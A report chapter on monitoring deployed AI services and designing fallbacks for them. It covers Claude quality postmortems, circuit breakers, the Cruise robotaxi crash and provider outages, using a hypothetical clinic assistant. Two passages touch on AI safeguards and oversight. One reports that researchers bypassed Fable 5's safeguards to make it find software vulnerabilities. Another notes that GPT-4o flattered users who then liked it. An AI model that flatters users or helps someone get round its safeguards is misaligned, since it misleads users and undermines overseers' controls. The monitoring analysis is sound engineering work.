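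A customer can use similar tests to find out whether a provider has changed a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a very cheap method that requests a single token (a word or fragment of a word) and records the probabilities the model assigned to the candidates. The researchers checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They flagged a change only when their statistic exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and also passed a fixed minimum. Such a strict rule makes sense for hourly tests, because a 5% false alarm rate would average more than one false alarm a day on each service.

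Some providers do not reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) considers a user who can only send prompts and read the answers, and must balance false alarms, missed changes and cost. Either method can detect that a model has changed, but a changed model may be better, worse or equally good.

### How many tasks does it take to see a decline?

To find out whether a model got worse, a team can compare its scores before and after a change. Suppose the old version completes 80% of a set of tasks and the new one only 77%. By the usual standards, the team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real decline. If each version gets its own random tasks, the number needed per version is roughly

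(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900,

or about 3,000. The first bracket reflects the two standards, the second measures how much the scores vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the decline. Because of the square, a decline half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

The team can save most of this effort by giving both versions the same tasks. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test counts only the tasks that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are 100 such tasks out of 1,000, and the old version is right on 65 of them and the new one on 35. The scores then differ by three percentage points. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 100 tosses produce 65 or more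 heads less than once in 500 attempts. With separate tasks for each version, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 20. At this rate of disagreement, some 870 shared tasks are as informative as 3,000 separate ones per version.

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon used the method to detect a drop of only 0.3 percentage points in a model that stored some of its working data at lower precision. This took about 20,000 tasks. When they ran an unchanged model a second time, tiny rounding differences reversed the result on 1.3% of tasks, so a few new failures are not evidence of a decline. In one large benchmark, nearly half of the tasks gave the same result in all ten runs. A team that only wants to detect declines can drop such tasks. For the clinic, these would be questions about opening hours that every version gets right.

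### Canary releases and complaints

In a canary release, a team gives a new version to a small share of users first, so that a failure affects few of them. If the clinic chose 5% of its traffic, the new version would answer 500 messages a day, and only one every two days would be urgent. A version that mishandled one urgent message in five would give its first bad reply to one after about ten days, so the clinic would learn almost nothing about urgent messages from two days without a failure. Collecting 14 urgent messages would take four weeks. The clinic could instead have the new version draft an answer to every message without sending it, and compare the drafts with the old version's replies. It would then have 14 urgent messages in a day and a half without exposing any patients to the new version's mistakes, though it would learn nothing about how patients react to the new replies.

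When all of these checks miss a failure, users may still complain. In the Microsoft data on AI services, 6.6% of the incidents that people reported were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those that monitors reported. But engineers resolved the incidents that monitors reported faster, partly because these often came with diagnostic data and a link to instructions.

Users also have to recognise that something is wrong before they complain. People whom GPT-4o flattered often liked it, and a patient whom the assistant tells to wait has no reason to object until the symptoms get worse. Surveys do not solve this problem because, as one attendee at the NIST workshops pointed out, most people ignore pop-up questions, and those who answer tend to be unhappy already.

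### Claude's three faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* shows how several of these signals can fail together. Anthropic serves its Claude models on three kinds of chip and through several cloud platforms. On 5 August 2025, some requests to its Sonnet 4 model, initially 0.8%, began going to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer inputs.

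On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the software that spreads requests across servers, sent many more requests to the wrong type of server. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some users repeatedly got poor answers while others noticed nothing.

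The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally caused Claude to insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies or make obvious syntax errors in code.

The third came from new code for choosing the next token, which Anthropic deployed at about the same time. The code triggered a dormant bug in the compiler, the program that translates software into instructions for the chip. The bug sometimes caused a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens to return completely wrong ones. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug by accident, and Anthropic removed the workaround because its engineers believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and even on whether debugging tools were on.

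Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. It gave several reasons for the delay:

- The first complaints looked like the normal variation in user feedback.
- Its evaluations did not capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and they were too noisy.
- Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.
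- Engineers had no clear way to connect complaints to recent changes. When complaints spiked on 29 August, they did not immediately suspect the load balancing change.
- Privacy controls limited which conversations they could read.

Suppose Sonnet 4 normally completed 80% of test tasks and failed every task that went to the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests affected, its score would fall to 79.4%, and by the formula above, detecting that drop would take about 62,000 tasks per version. With 16% affected, the score would fall to 67%, and fewer than 200 tasks would be enough. For more than three weeks, an average score was therefore unlikely to reveal the fault. By the end of August, a small test could have found it if the test requests were routed the same way as users' requests.

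Anthropic found a fault in one model without immediately finding the same fault in another. Willison (2025) quoted an early status notice in which the company said that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours, until 28 August, and that it had undone the change responsible. The postmortem gives the same dates for the stray characters in Opus 4.1, but has them continuing in Sonnet 4 until 2 September. If both documents describe the same fault, as the dates suggest, Sonnet 4 users still had the fault for five days after Anthropic fixed it in Opus 4.1.

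Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on its production systems, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, another account of three overlapping problems. This time the problems were in the software around the model servers, which worked properly.

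On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users had to wait so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic judged the decline in results acceptable, but its users did not. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April it reversed the change.

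On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its choices. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug, which appeared only in sessions that had sat idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, one of them by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

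On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make Claude less wordy. It limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks in that evaluation. If the drop was from 80% to 77%, and each prompt was tested on different tasks, detecting it reliably would have required about 3,000 tasks per prompt.

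Users had correctly sensed the decline but could not see its causes. bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, replied to one user's detailed analysis on the forum Hacker News, writing that another change had hidden Claude's reasoning from the screen without reducing it. After the postmortem, Willison (2026) concluded in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the complaints had real causes outside the models themselves.

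The six faults lasted between four days and almost five weeks:

| Fault | Began | Main fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters in replies | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Wrong candidate tokens | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September | up to 18 |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
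| Repeated loss of reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Word limits in the prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The changes Anthropic promised in 2025 seem to have helped where it made them. In 2026 it could confirm immediately that its model servers were unaffected, which it could not have done the previous August. But it had also promised more sensitive evaluations, and the ones it ran on the new prompt for several weeks missed a drop that a broader set later found. Continuous tests on the model servers would have caught the March bug only if a test left a Claude Code session idle for an hour and then resumed it. The next failures came from outside the parts that failed in 2025, where Anthropic had strengthened its monitoring.

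In both years, Anthropic relied on users to identify the problems, and in 2026 it credited them with making the fixes possible. To address the gaps in the second episode, it promised to have more employees use the public version of Claude Code, run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt, and gradually release changes that might make Claude less capable.

### Privacy and the need to investigate

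Anthropic's internal controls restrict engineers' access to conversations with Claude, especially those that users have not sent in as feedback. These limits protect users, but in 2025 they also left engineers without many of the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs behind Claude's failures. The examples they could examine came disproportionately from people who had noticed a problem and reported it.

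Rao and colleagues list security and privacy risks as one barrier to monitoring. Logs can contain personal data that a company may not legally share without consent. Removing names may not be enough, because the times and details of someone's activity can still identify them. Summaries of many conversations reveal less about each person, but they also give the team less detail for investigating a particular failure.

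The clinic has the same conflict, but it is more serious because patients' messages may contain confidential medical information. The clinic's hazard analysis listed the release of private medical information as a loss, and a searchable archive of 10,000 messages a day makes that loss more likely. To reduce the conflict, the clinic can have nurses grade the 180 messages that the filter selects, since they already read patients' messages as part of treatment. The nurses can then pass the mishandled ones to the engineers without names or dates. But the engineers otherwise need the patient's exact words. If the redaction replaces "a bit of tightness" with "[symptom]", they lose the phrase that may have triggered the failure.

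The clinic also needs to keep messages long enough to trace the patients affected. If it relies on random grading and deletes messages after seven days, then on average it discovers the failure after 50 patients have received bad advice but can trace only the last 14, so nobody can phone the other 36. Before choosing a retention period, the clinic should estimate how long a failure could go unnoticed. It can then keep the messages for longer than that in the patients' medical records, where nurses but not engineers can read them.

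## What should the system do by itself when its AI component cannot be trusted?

If a test at three in the morning shows that the clinic's assistant is giving dangerous advice, the engineers may be asleep while patients keep writing. The system needs a fallback for when its AI component is unavailable or cannot be trusted, and a rule for when to switch to it. Control engineers worked on this problem long before language models existed, because they too wanted to use capable software that they could not fully verify.

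### Switching while recovery is still possible

In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha developed the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller runs the machine most of the time, although nobody has proved it safe. A second controller does the job less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor tracks the machine and switches to the simple controller before it is too late for that controller to prevent an accident. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, which pairs sophisticated new flight control software with a second version based on the older 747. Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance, because the case for safety rests on checks made while the system runs.

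The monitor must not switch too late. Suppose a learned controller drives a vehicle at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and the simple controller can only brake. After the switch, half a second passes before the brakes take effect, and the vehicle then slows by 6 metres per second every second. To stop, it needs

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres.

The monitor must therefore switch when an obstacle is still at least 26.25 metres away. If it switches at 20 metres, only 12.5 metres remain for braking, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 31 km/h.

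In practice, engineers add a margin to the distance at which the monitor switches to braking. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle can travel 1.5 metres between checks, and a wet road that halves the braking force raises the stopping distance to 45 metres. But a monitor that always switches at 45 metres will also brake for many obstacles that the learned controller would have steered around.

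The calculation depends on the monitor measuring distance and speed correctly and on the vehicle being safe once it has stopped, but not on the quality of the learned controller.

### What carries over to language models

The check and the fallback belong outside the model. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) states that "prompts are not enforceable constraints". If the clinic adds a line to the prompt forbidding the assistant to tell patients with chest pain to wait, it is relying on the component it has stopped trusting. The symptom list is outside the model, so it still works when the model does not follow its prompt.

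Dai and colleagues also distinguish structural constraints, such as the rule that a warehouse cannot ship more than it holds, from semantic constraints, which concern the content a model generates. Software can check many structural constraints exactly, and it can often check an AI agent's actions this way. For example, when a patient asks an assistant to cancel an appointment, a program can confirm that the appointment belongs to that patient before the request reaches the calendar.

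Replies to patients are much harder to check. A vehicle approaches an obstacle gradually, so the monitor can calculate how much room is left, but text has no equivalent distance. "You can wait until Monday" and "You can't wait until Monday" differ by one word and give opposite advice. Since nobody can define exactly which replies are safe, the clinic's monitor has to be its incomplete symptom list or another unverified model. Either can prevent many bad replies, but without the guarantee that Simplex gives the vehicle.

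The timing calculation does carry over to the clinic. One of the clinic's safety constraints is that a clinician must know about every urgent patient within five minutes. If nurses take up to three minutes to open an alert, the automated checks have two minutes to finish and pass the message on. If the checks have not finished by then, the system should send the message to a nurse anyway. Engineers can test this rule with a clock, without defining safe text. The clinic also has an advantage over the vehicle, because it can hold a reply for a few seconds while a check runs.

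### Five fallbacks for the clinic

Suppose that 600 of the clinic's 10,000 daily messages mention a symptom, and that a member of staff takes two minutes to answer a message. The clinic could prepare these fallbacks, starting with the one that preserves the most service:

| Fallback | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower task | The assistant handles only messages that mention no symptom, and nurses answer the other 600 | 20 hours of nurses' time a day |
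| Fixed reply | Every patient gets the same text, with an emergency number and the clinic's number | Nobody gets an answer in writing, and patients must judge their own urgency |
| Rule-based routing | Software sends messages with listed symptom terms to nurses at once, and the rest wait for staff | Urgent messages with unusual wording end up in the slow queue |
| Manual service | Staff read and answer everything | 333 hours of work a day, or about 42 eight-hour shifts |
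| Shutdown | The clinic closes the inbox and tells patients to phone | Patients who cannot phone lose access, and someone still has to read the messages already waiting |

Switching to another supplier's model might preserve more of the service than any of these, but only if the fault lies in the model.

The safest fallback depends on what has failed, so one further down the table is not always safer. If the assistant is misjudging urgency, the narrower task is a good choice, as long as the symptom list does the sorting instead of the assistant. If the alert service has crashed, rule-based routing sends urgent messages to a screen that shows nothing. The fixed reply is safer in that case because patients can act on it without the clinic's software.

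The fixed reply shifts work to the staff who answer the phones. If a third of the patients phone and each call takes three minutes, answering them takes 167 staff hours a day. Urgent callers could then have to wait behind people asking about prescriptions, so the emergency number needs its own line.

Rule-based routing can miss urgent messages too. If the list recognises eight of the ten that arrive each day, it misses two, as many as the failing assistant. Those two patients are better off in one respect, because nobody has told them that they can wait. However, ten staff can answer only 2,400 messages in an eight-hour day, so the slow queue would grow by thousands of messages daily and the two patients might wait for days. The clinic should therefore send the fixed reply to everyone in that queue immediately. Manual service has the same problem if too few people are available, and staff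 who answer messages in order of arrival may reach an urgent one last.

These figures are invented, but a real clinic can work out its own before a failure. If it has only ten people to answer messages, it doesn't have a manual service to fall back on, even if its emergency plan includes one.

### Circuit breakers

Programmers often automate the switch with a circuit breaker, software that stops sending work to a failing component. Like an electrical circuit breaker, it lets everything through when it is closed. It counts failures, and when they pass a threshold, it opens and sends every request straight to the fallback. After a set time it becomes half-open and lets a few trial requests through, then closes if they succeed or reopens if they fail.

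At the clinic, a breaker might open when ten of the last 50 requests have failed. At seven messages a minute, a complete outage would open it in about a minute and a half. Patients would then get the fallback immediately instead of waiting for a timeout, and an overloaded server would have time to recover.

The breaker has to count the right events. One that did not count malformed responses, for example, would not have stopped the system in Paul and Nandy's study that retried all weekend.

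A breaker that counts only errors would also miss the clinic's failure, so it needs triggers based on behaviour too. It could trip when the assistant replies badly to test messages, when nurses start overruling more replies, or when the assistant disagrees with the symptom list. For an agent, it could trip when the agent repeats the same tool call or spends money unusually fast.

A more sensitive trigger catches faults sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose that a single bad reply in the clinic's hourly batch of 14 urgent test messages opens the breaker, and that even a healthy assistant mishandles one such message in 1,000. A false alarm will then open the breaker about once every three days, each time giving the nurses hours of extra work. If the trigger requires two bad replies in a batch, false alarms drop to about one every 15 months. The chance of catching the clinic's fault in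 the first batch falls from 96% to 80%, but the chance of catching it by the second batch is 96%. For most clinics, having so few false alarms would justify an extra hour's delay in about one case in six.

The half-open state is riskier. Three successful trial requests are decent evidence that a server that was down has recovered, but an assistant that still has the clinic's fault handles three urgent test messages correctly 51% of the time. Requiring 14 correct replies reduces this to 4%, but a breaker that tries again every hour still has about a two in three chance of closing by mistake within a day. A breaker that opened because of bad behaviour should therefore stay open until a person has looked at the evidence and closed it. The trial messages should come from invented patients, since a real one would bear the consequences of a failed trial.

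### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated driverless robotaxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, one of them hit a pedestrian and then dragged her along the road while performing a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. It filed their reports with a California regulator, with parts of Exponent's blacked out (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the two accounts into one timeline. He recommends assuming that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

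At about 9:29 pm, the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove towards a crossing on the far side of the junction, where a woman was walking against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, with oncoming traffic ahead of her. The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

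Until the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi's software tracked her correctly. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way. After the impact, it tracked her only intermittently. She landed in the robotaxi's lane when it was 6.55 metres away, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated, in a similar way to the 26.25-metre example, that this was the last moment when a brake command could have avoided contact. The robotaxi sent the command about half a second later and hit her at 30 km/h.

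Exponent wrote in its summary that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the first collision. This seems inconsistent with Exponent's own calculation, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the last moment when the robotaxi could have braked in time. Koopman concludes that the robotaxi had enough time to stop. Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, which is plausible given how slowly people react to surprises at night.

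The robotaxi ran over the woman with its front wheel and stopped with her underneath. Cruise had programmed several responses to a collision, including staying in place and pulling over out of traffic. The choice depended partly on which side of the vehicle had been hit, which the software determined from its most recent tracking data. Just before the impact, the woman was so low and so close that the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, detected only her raised leg. The software located her beside the vehicle instead of in front of it, classified the crash as a side impact and selected the pull-over response.

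A map error also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over should end, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software did not accept the position. The robotaxi stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on, dragging the woman about six metres at up to 12 km/h. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software never identified them as part of a person. She survived with severe injuries.

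A different fallback stopped the vehicle. Cruise had defined five "degraded states" for malfunctions. In the mildest, the robotaxi could finish its shift before a repair. In the others, in order of increasing severity, it would return to base, pull over, slow to a stop away from junctions, or stop quickly in its lane. As it dragged the woman, one rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. The wheel-speed sensors detected the mismatch, and the vehicle entered a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact. It stopped three seconds later. Koopman notes that without this fallback, it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

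Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the parts worked as designed, but the design was wrong for the situation. Koopman points out that the industry calls the goal of a pull-over a "minimal risk condition", but the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the risk is not as low as possible.

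Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered all 950 driverless systems with the faulty collision software. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its vehicles had driven just over five million miles, and the October collision was their first to injure a pedestrian. At the estimated rates, a fleet would have a 61% to 95% chance of driving five million miles without such a collision, so a clean record over that distance is little evidence of how well the fallback works. Cruise said its updated software would have kept the robotaxi still after the October collision.

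### A fallback that relies on the failed component

The Cruise vehicle's choice between staying put and pulling over depended on the same tracking that had just lost the pedestrian. The wheel sensors helped because they measured the vehicle's movement instead. They could detect that the vehicle was not moving as it should, though they could not identify a person under it.

Designers can apply this by triggering the fallback with information from outside the suspect component. They can also have the system choose, when that information is in doubt, the action that requires the least knowledge of the situation. The robotaxi needed to locate everyone around and beneath it to pull over safely, but not to stay still. Koopman argues that it should at least have waited for a remote operator's approval before moving again.

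Staying still is sometimes wrong, since a stationary vehicle can block a fire engine. Stranded Cruise robotaxis had been heavily criticized for blocking traffic in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design. But the software had classified the object the car hit as a possible pedestrian, and moving off with a person possibly underneath was much more dangerous than blocking the street.

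The clinic could make the same mistake in a less visible way if the assistant wrote a one-line summary of every message and the symptom list scanned the summaries because they are shorter and tidier. If the assistant turned "my chest feels tight" into "patient feels unwell", both the assistant and its safeguard would miss the problem, so the list has to scan the patient's own words.

### What Cruise told the authorities

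By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging. Cruise met regulators that day and showed or tried to show them a full video, but nobody described the dragging aloud. Connection problems probably spoiled the video in three of the meetings. Journalists saw a version that left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

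Carrier Management (2024) reports that the state's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, the maximum, for withholding information for 15 days. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024), prosecutors announced a further $500,000 criminal fine. Quinn Emanuel had found no proof that Cruise's staff set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes and an "us versus them" attitude. Cruise still accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.

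### Newer rules, mostly untested

Recent proposals try to specify fallbacks in advance, but few come with evidence. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a preprint from the robotics certification company Wybe Labs, gives robots five steps to follow when something goes wrong: secure whatever they are holding, announce their status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the person responsible and wait for help. A robot that followed this order after a collision could repeat Cruise's mistake, because it would move before anyone had checked that moving was safe.

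Eide and Holt also propose thresholds for allowing a robot to work with limited supervision in a place such as a care home. The robot would need at least 400 supervised hours, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, and a score of at least 98% for following the fallback steps. They describe these values as proposals that have not been empirically validated. The intervention limit is a weak test. It allows one intervention in 400 hours, and if interventions occur at random, a robot that needs them at twice the permitted rate would still pass about 41% of the time.

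Dai and colleagues propose a graduated response for AI that runs operations such as supply chains. When a measurement crosses a hard limit, the system narrows the range of actions the AI may take. If the problem persists, the system reverts to a conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, a person must approve each commitment. In one example, the system checks whether factory orders swing much more than customer demand. Its fallback is an inventory rule that reorders up to a fixed level. Researchers have understood this rule's behaviour for decades, which makes it similar to Sha's simple controller. Dai and colleagues advise setting the thresholds by weighing missed failures against false alarms, delays and reviewers' workload, but they provide no values and have not tested the scheme.

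*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a fallback used in a clinical trial. Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, used a learning algorithm to decide twice a day whether to send a prompt. When the algorithm could not retrieve the data it needed, the system chose at random, with equal probability, whether to send one. This kept the trial going and its records complete, but the paper does not report how the random choices affected anyone's brushing. Random choice is acceptable there because an unnecessary reminder does little harm. At the clinic, it would leave about five of the ten urgent patients waiting, which is worse than the original failure.

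Two of their other trials had problems that would undermine a fallback. In HeartSteps, which encouraged physical activity, the algorithm used estimated step counts when the real ones arrived late. The system did not log the estimates and later overwrote them with the real counts, so researchers could not reconstruct some of its decisions. In the pilot of MiWaves, an app for reducing cannabis use, the algorithm and the software that delivered its messages ran on the same machine. Memory problems eventually crashed both and could also have crashed a fallback running there.

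## What if the failure lies with the supplier of the model?

Most deployers do not run the model they depend on. The clinic's software sends every patient message to a provider's servers, and if something goes wrong there, the clinic's engineers can only wait or switch to something else. An outage can make the model unavailable for hours. A rate limit, which caps how much a customer may send per minute, can block some messages while others go through. The provider can also change the model's behaviour without notice, retire the version the clinic uses, or withdraw the model overnight for legal or safety reasons.

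### Availability in hours

Providers publish their availability, the percentage of time that a service works. An availability of 99.5% allows 3.6 hours of outage in 30 days. In that time, the clinic would receive 1,500 messages, one or two of them urgent.

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) collects all the outages and incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had reported on their status pages up to August 2024. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives newer figures from status pages, for the 90 days to 4 September 2026.

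| Service | Average to August 2024 | 90 days to September 2026 | Outage in 30 days at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 99.82% | 99.94% | 26 minutes |
| ChatGPT | 99.66% | 99.64% | 2.6 hours |
| Anthropic API | 99.92% | 99.5% | 3.6 hours |
| Claude chatbot | 99.84% | 99.4% | 4.3 hours |

Individual customers can fare worse than these averages. The older figures count a minute of partial outage, which affects only some users, as 0.3 of a minute. All 25 outages of Anthropic's API in that period were partial. Counting them in full lowers its availability to about 99.72%, so an affected customer could have lost two hours in 30 days instead of 35 minutes. OpenAI also warns on its status page that availability varies with a customer's subscription, model and features.

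Half of the incidents affecting OpenAI's API ended within 1.23 hours, and half of those affecting Anthropic's within 0.77 hours. The averages were much longer, at 2.56 and 2.81 hours, because a few incidents lasted more than a day. Fewer than one in ten of Anthropic's incidents ended within ten minutes. The clinic has a five-minute limit for urgent patients, so it can almost never wait for the provider to recover. Failures were most common during working hours on the US west coast.

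User complaints suggest that disruption has since become more frequent. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* summarises an analysis of data from Downdetector, a site where people report outages. The analysis counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of reports. Across four AI apps, there were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later, 39 of them for Claude. But Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, so user growth could have pushed it over the threshold even if it was no less reliable. ChatGPT's typical daily number of reports fell by almost half in the year to April 2026.

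### Three providers at once

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Outages are common, but Walker (2026) pointed out that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it is unusual for all three to go down together.

Anthropic's main incident lasted from 13:26 to 16:16 UTC and affected several generations of Claude. The company blamed an unspecified infrastructure problem. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error at OpenAI began at about 14:43 and kept some users out of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for about half an hour. A second period of errors followed. Some Grok services were disrupted for three and a half hours. SpaceXAI, which now develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to the "compute partners" affected.

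Nobody has confirmed a common cause. Much of the coverage blamed a Microsoft data centre region, but Notebookcheck found no record of such a failure in Microsoft's public history. Google's Gemini had no official outage.

Chu and colleagues found no correlation between outages at different providers, and suggested using one provider's service as a backup for another's. Their counts for the APIs support this, since OpenAI's API had an outage on only one of the 25 days when Anthropic's did. The evidence for the chatbots is less clear, because ChatGPT had an outage on 24% of the days when Claude did (seven of 29), compared with 11% of all days. Both chatbots fail more often on weekdays, which may explain part of the difference.

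A single day in September does not overturn that finding, but a deployer can no longer assume that two providers will fail separately. Outsiders can rarely tell which services share a data centre or cloud company, so the clinic should ask both suppliers where their models run before it pays for the second.

The deployer should also detect outages itself. On 3 September, OpenAI opened its public incident 15 minutes after the routing error began, by which time the clinic would have received about 100 messages. A deployer also can't count on an explanation afterwards. Only 6% of the 537 incident reports that Chu and colleagues analysed included a postmortem.

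### Rate limits and retries

Requests also fail when the provider's service is up. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found that about 5% of its customers' requests to AI models fail in production, and that capacity limits cause nearly 60% of these failures. At that rate, the clinic would have 500 failed requests a day. Most patients might notice only a short delay, because software usually retries failed requests.

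Retries can make a shortage worse. If three layers of the clinic's software each make up to three attempts, one message can generate 27 requests, and the extra ones use up capacity that other patients' messages need. The clinic should retry in only one layer, wait longer after each failure, and randomize the waits so that delayed messages are not all resent at once.

Retrying also needs a time limit. Three attempts of 30 seconds each, with pauses of 5 and 10 seconds, take 105 seconds of the two minutes that the clinic allows for automated steps, which leaves too little time for a fourth. If failures continue across many messages, a circuit breaker should stop the attempts altogether.

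### Changed, retired and withdrawn models

A provider's new model can alter a system's delays, costs and failure rates without an obvious code change, according to Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*. Many providers let customers pin a version, which means requesting a fixed release instead of a name that always refers to the newest one. Pinning lets the clinic test an update before patients receive its replies. It does not protect against server faults, such as those at Anthropic in August 2025, so the clinic still needs its hourly test messages. Providers eventually retire old versions, and the clinic should test a successor well before that happens.

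A supplier may withdraw a model without warning. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

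The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but its customers lost access regardless of who was right. The Commerce Department lifted the export controls after Anthropic made several security commitments, including reporting malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after almost three weeks.

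Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, and that blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. A company with a coding assistant built on Fable 5 therefore got back a system that behaved differently, and had reason to test it again before relying on it.

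Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a deployer that had kept its tested setup for Opus 4.8 could have gone back to it the same evening. That backup would not have helped on 3 September, when the outage affected Opus 4.8 too. A model from another provider is better protection against outages, but one government can restrict several companies. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

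### Why a second model is a weaker backup than it looks

During an outage, a backup model mainly needs to be available. If the clinic wants the backup to check or replace a model that gives bad answers, the backup must also be right where the first model is wrong.

Suppose that two models each fail on 1% of messages. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01%, or one of the clinic's messages a day. If 30% of the failures are shared, both fail on about 0.3%, or 30 messages a day. More generally, two models with the same failure rate p both fail on a share of

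p² + ρ × p × (1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the models always fail together.

Measured correlations are often higher than 0.3. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models on a mix of standard benchmarks and found an average correlation of 0.46 between models from different developers and 0.53 between models from the same developer. At a correlation of 0.46, the clinic's two models would fail on the same 46 messages a day. Choosing a different developer would help, but not much. The benchmarks differ from patients' messages, so these figures are only a rough guide.

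Adding more models does not solve the problem. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A system that picks one of the models' answers could therefore score at most 94.8%. A statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models had predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3% of the problems. The 5.2% figure rests on just 17 problems, though, and any problem with a wrong answer key would also count as a shared failure.

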